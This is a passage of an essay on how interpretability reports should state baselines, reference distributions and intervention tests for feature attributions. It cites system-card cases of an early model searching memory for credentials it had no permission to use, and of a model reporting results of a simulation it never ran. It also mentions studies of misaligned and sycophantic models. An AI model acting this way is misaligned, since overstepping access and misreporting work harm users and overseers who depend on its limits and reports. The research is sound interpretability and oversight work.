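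They also tested the ranking another way, by steering models with each of the top 100 features, adding the feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it, and using GPT-5 to grade the new answers. More of these features changed the behaviour than in a comparison set of 100 features, chosen because their activity differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one. The top-ranked feature also had the strongest effect when they steered a normal model to misbehave. It ranked first again in a second study, of a model that agreed too readily with users' beliefs. This is good evidence that the method finds useful features, whatever the right baseline is.

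Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives less detail about attributions. Anthropic sometimes used "gradient attributions of model outputs to feature activations" to identify important learned features, but its description of the method doesn't mention a baseline. The omission may matter little for a rarely active feature, because its average activation is close to zero and the two most natural baselines, zero and the average, nearly agree. It matters more for a feature that is often active.

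Anthropic also relied on steering, and one result shows why a single attribution may not be enough. In one session, an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had no permission to use, while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Weakening the feature reduced the searching because the model pursued its task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model more often recognised the danger and refused. A single positive or negative number cannot show that changing the feature in either direction reduced the searching.

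Some evidence from inside a model has no zero point of this kind, so centring has no bearing on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 bases its internal analysis on a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions. In one example, the model reported the results of a simulation it had never run, and the descriptions at those words suggested that it was inventing those results. The auditor has to ask whether such descriptions are accurate, and the earlier card warns that a similar tool may make up details.

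### What a report should state

Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for claims about models' internals to be falsifiable and reproducible. For an attribution, this means giving readers enough information to recalculate the number and check whether the conclusion is wrong. Five items provide most of this information, and they support different claims.

| What to state | What it tells the overseer | Claims it supports |
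|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | Which cases, prompts or tokens the averages come from, and how they are weighted | Level and ranking, and contrasts read from one curve when features interact |
| Baseline | What stands in for the feature or component: an average, zero, or its value in another case | Level and ranking |
| Results under a second baseline | Whether the sign and the order depend on the first choice | Ranking, and the sign of a level |
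| Stability across retraining | Whether the finding belongs to one trained model or recurs in others | Any of the four, when it concerns future versions or the data |
| Intervention test | What the model does when the feature or component changes | Contrast, and non-use within the range tested |

For an additive model, the reference distribution determines the baseline, because the baseline is the average over that distribution. Inside a network, the baseline can be independent of the reference distribution. For example, a researcher may choose a set of prompts carefully and then replace a head's output with zero. When features interact, the weights also change the shape of each curve, as they changed the size of the effects in the COMPAS models.

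The second baseline should be one an informed reader might have preferred. For a lender, the obvious pair is the two groups the CFPB accepts. For a component, the pair might be zero and the average over similar prompts. Comparing those two would have revealed the twelve neurons whose signal was almost the same for every question about capital cities. If the ranking changes, the report can give both results and state the baseline for each, or avoid naming a main reason. In an additive model, this check takes one subtraction per feature.

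Retraining matters less when the question is why a deployed model refused someone. Zhang and colleagues similarly accept that one identifiable solution may be enough for automating decisions, where people mainly need predictable behaviour, but consider it unsafe as a source of insight into the data. Retraining a frontier model just to test an explanation is rarely practical, but a laboratory can at least repeat the analysis on the version it releases. Anthropic analysed early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training.

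An intervention test should resemble the overseer's intended use. If an engineer plans to delete a component, the test should delete it, and if several components might compensate for one another, the test should remove them together. It should also include cases the model already gets right. Without those, the sign study would have reported the errors that the edit flipped in Llama but missed the correct minus signs that the same edit broke.

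The claim that a model does not use a feature is the hardest of the four to support. In a purely additive model, a flat curve for that feature is enough. In a network, one changed output refutes the claim, but no number of unchanged outputs proves it without some limit on how sharply the model can respond. A report on a forbidden feature should therefore state which values the testers tried, in which cases, and whether they changed related features at the same time. A lender that varied only postcode would miss a response that occurs only when postcode and home ownership change together.
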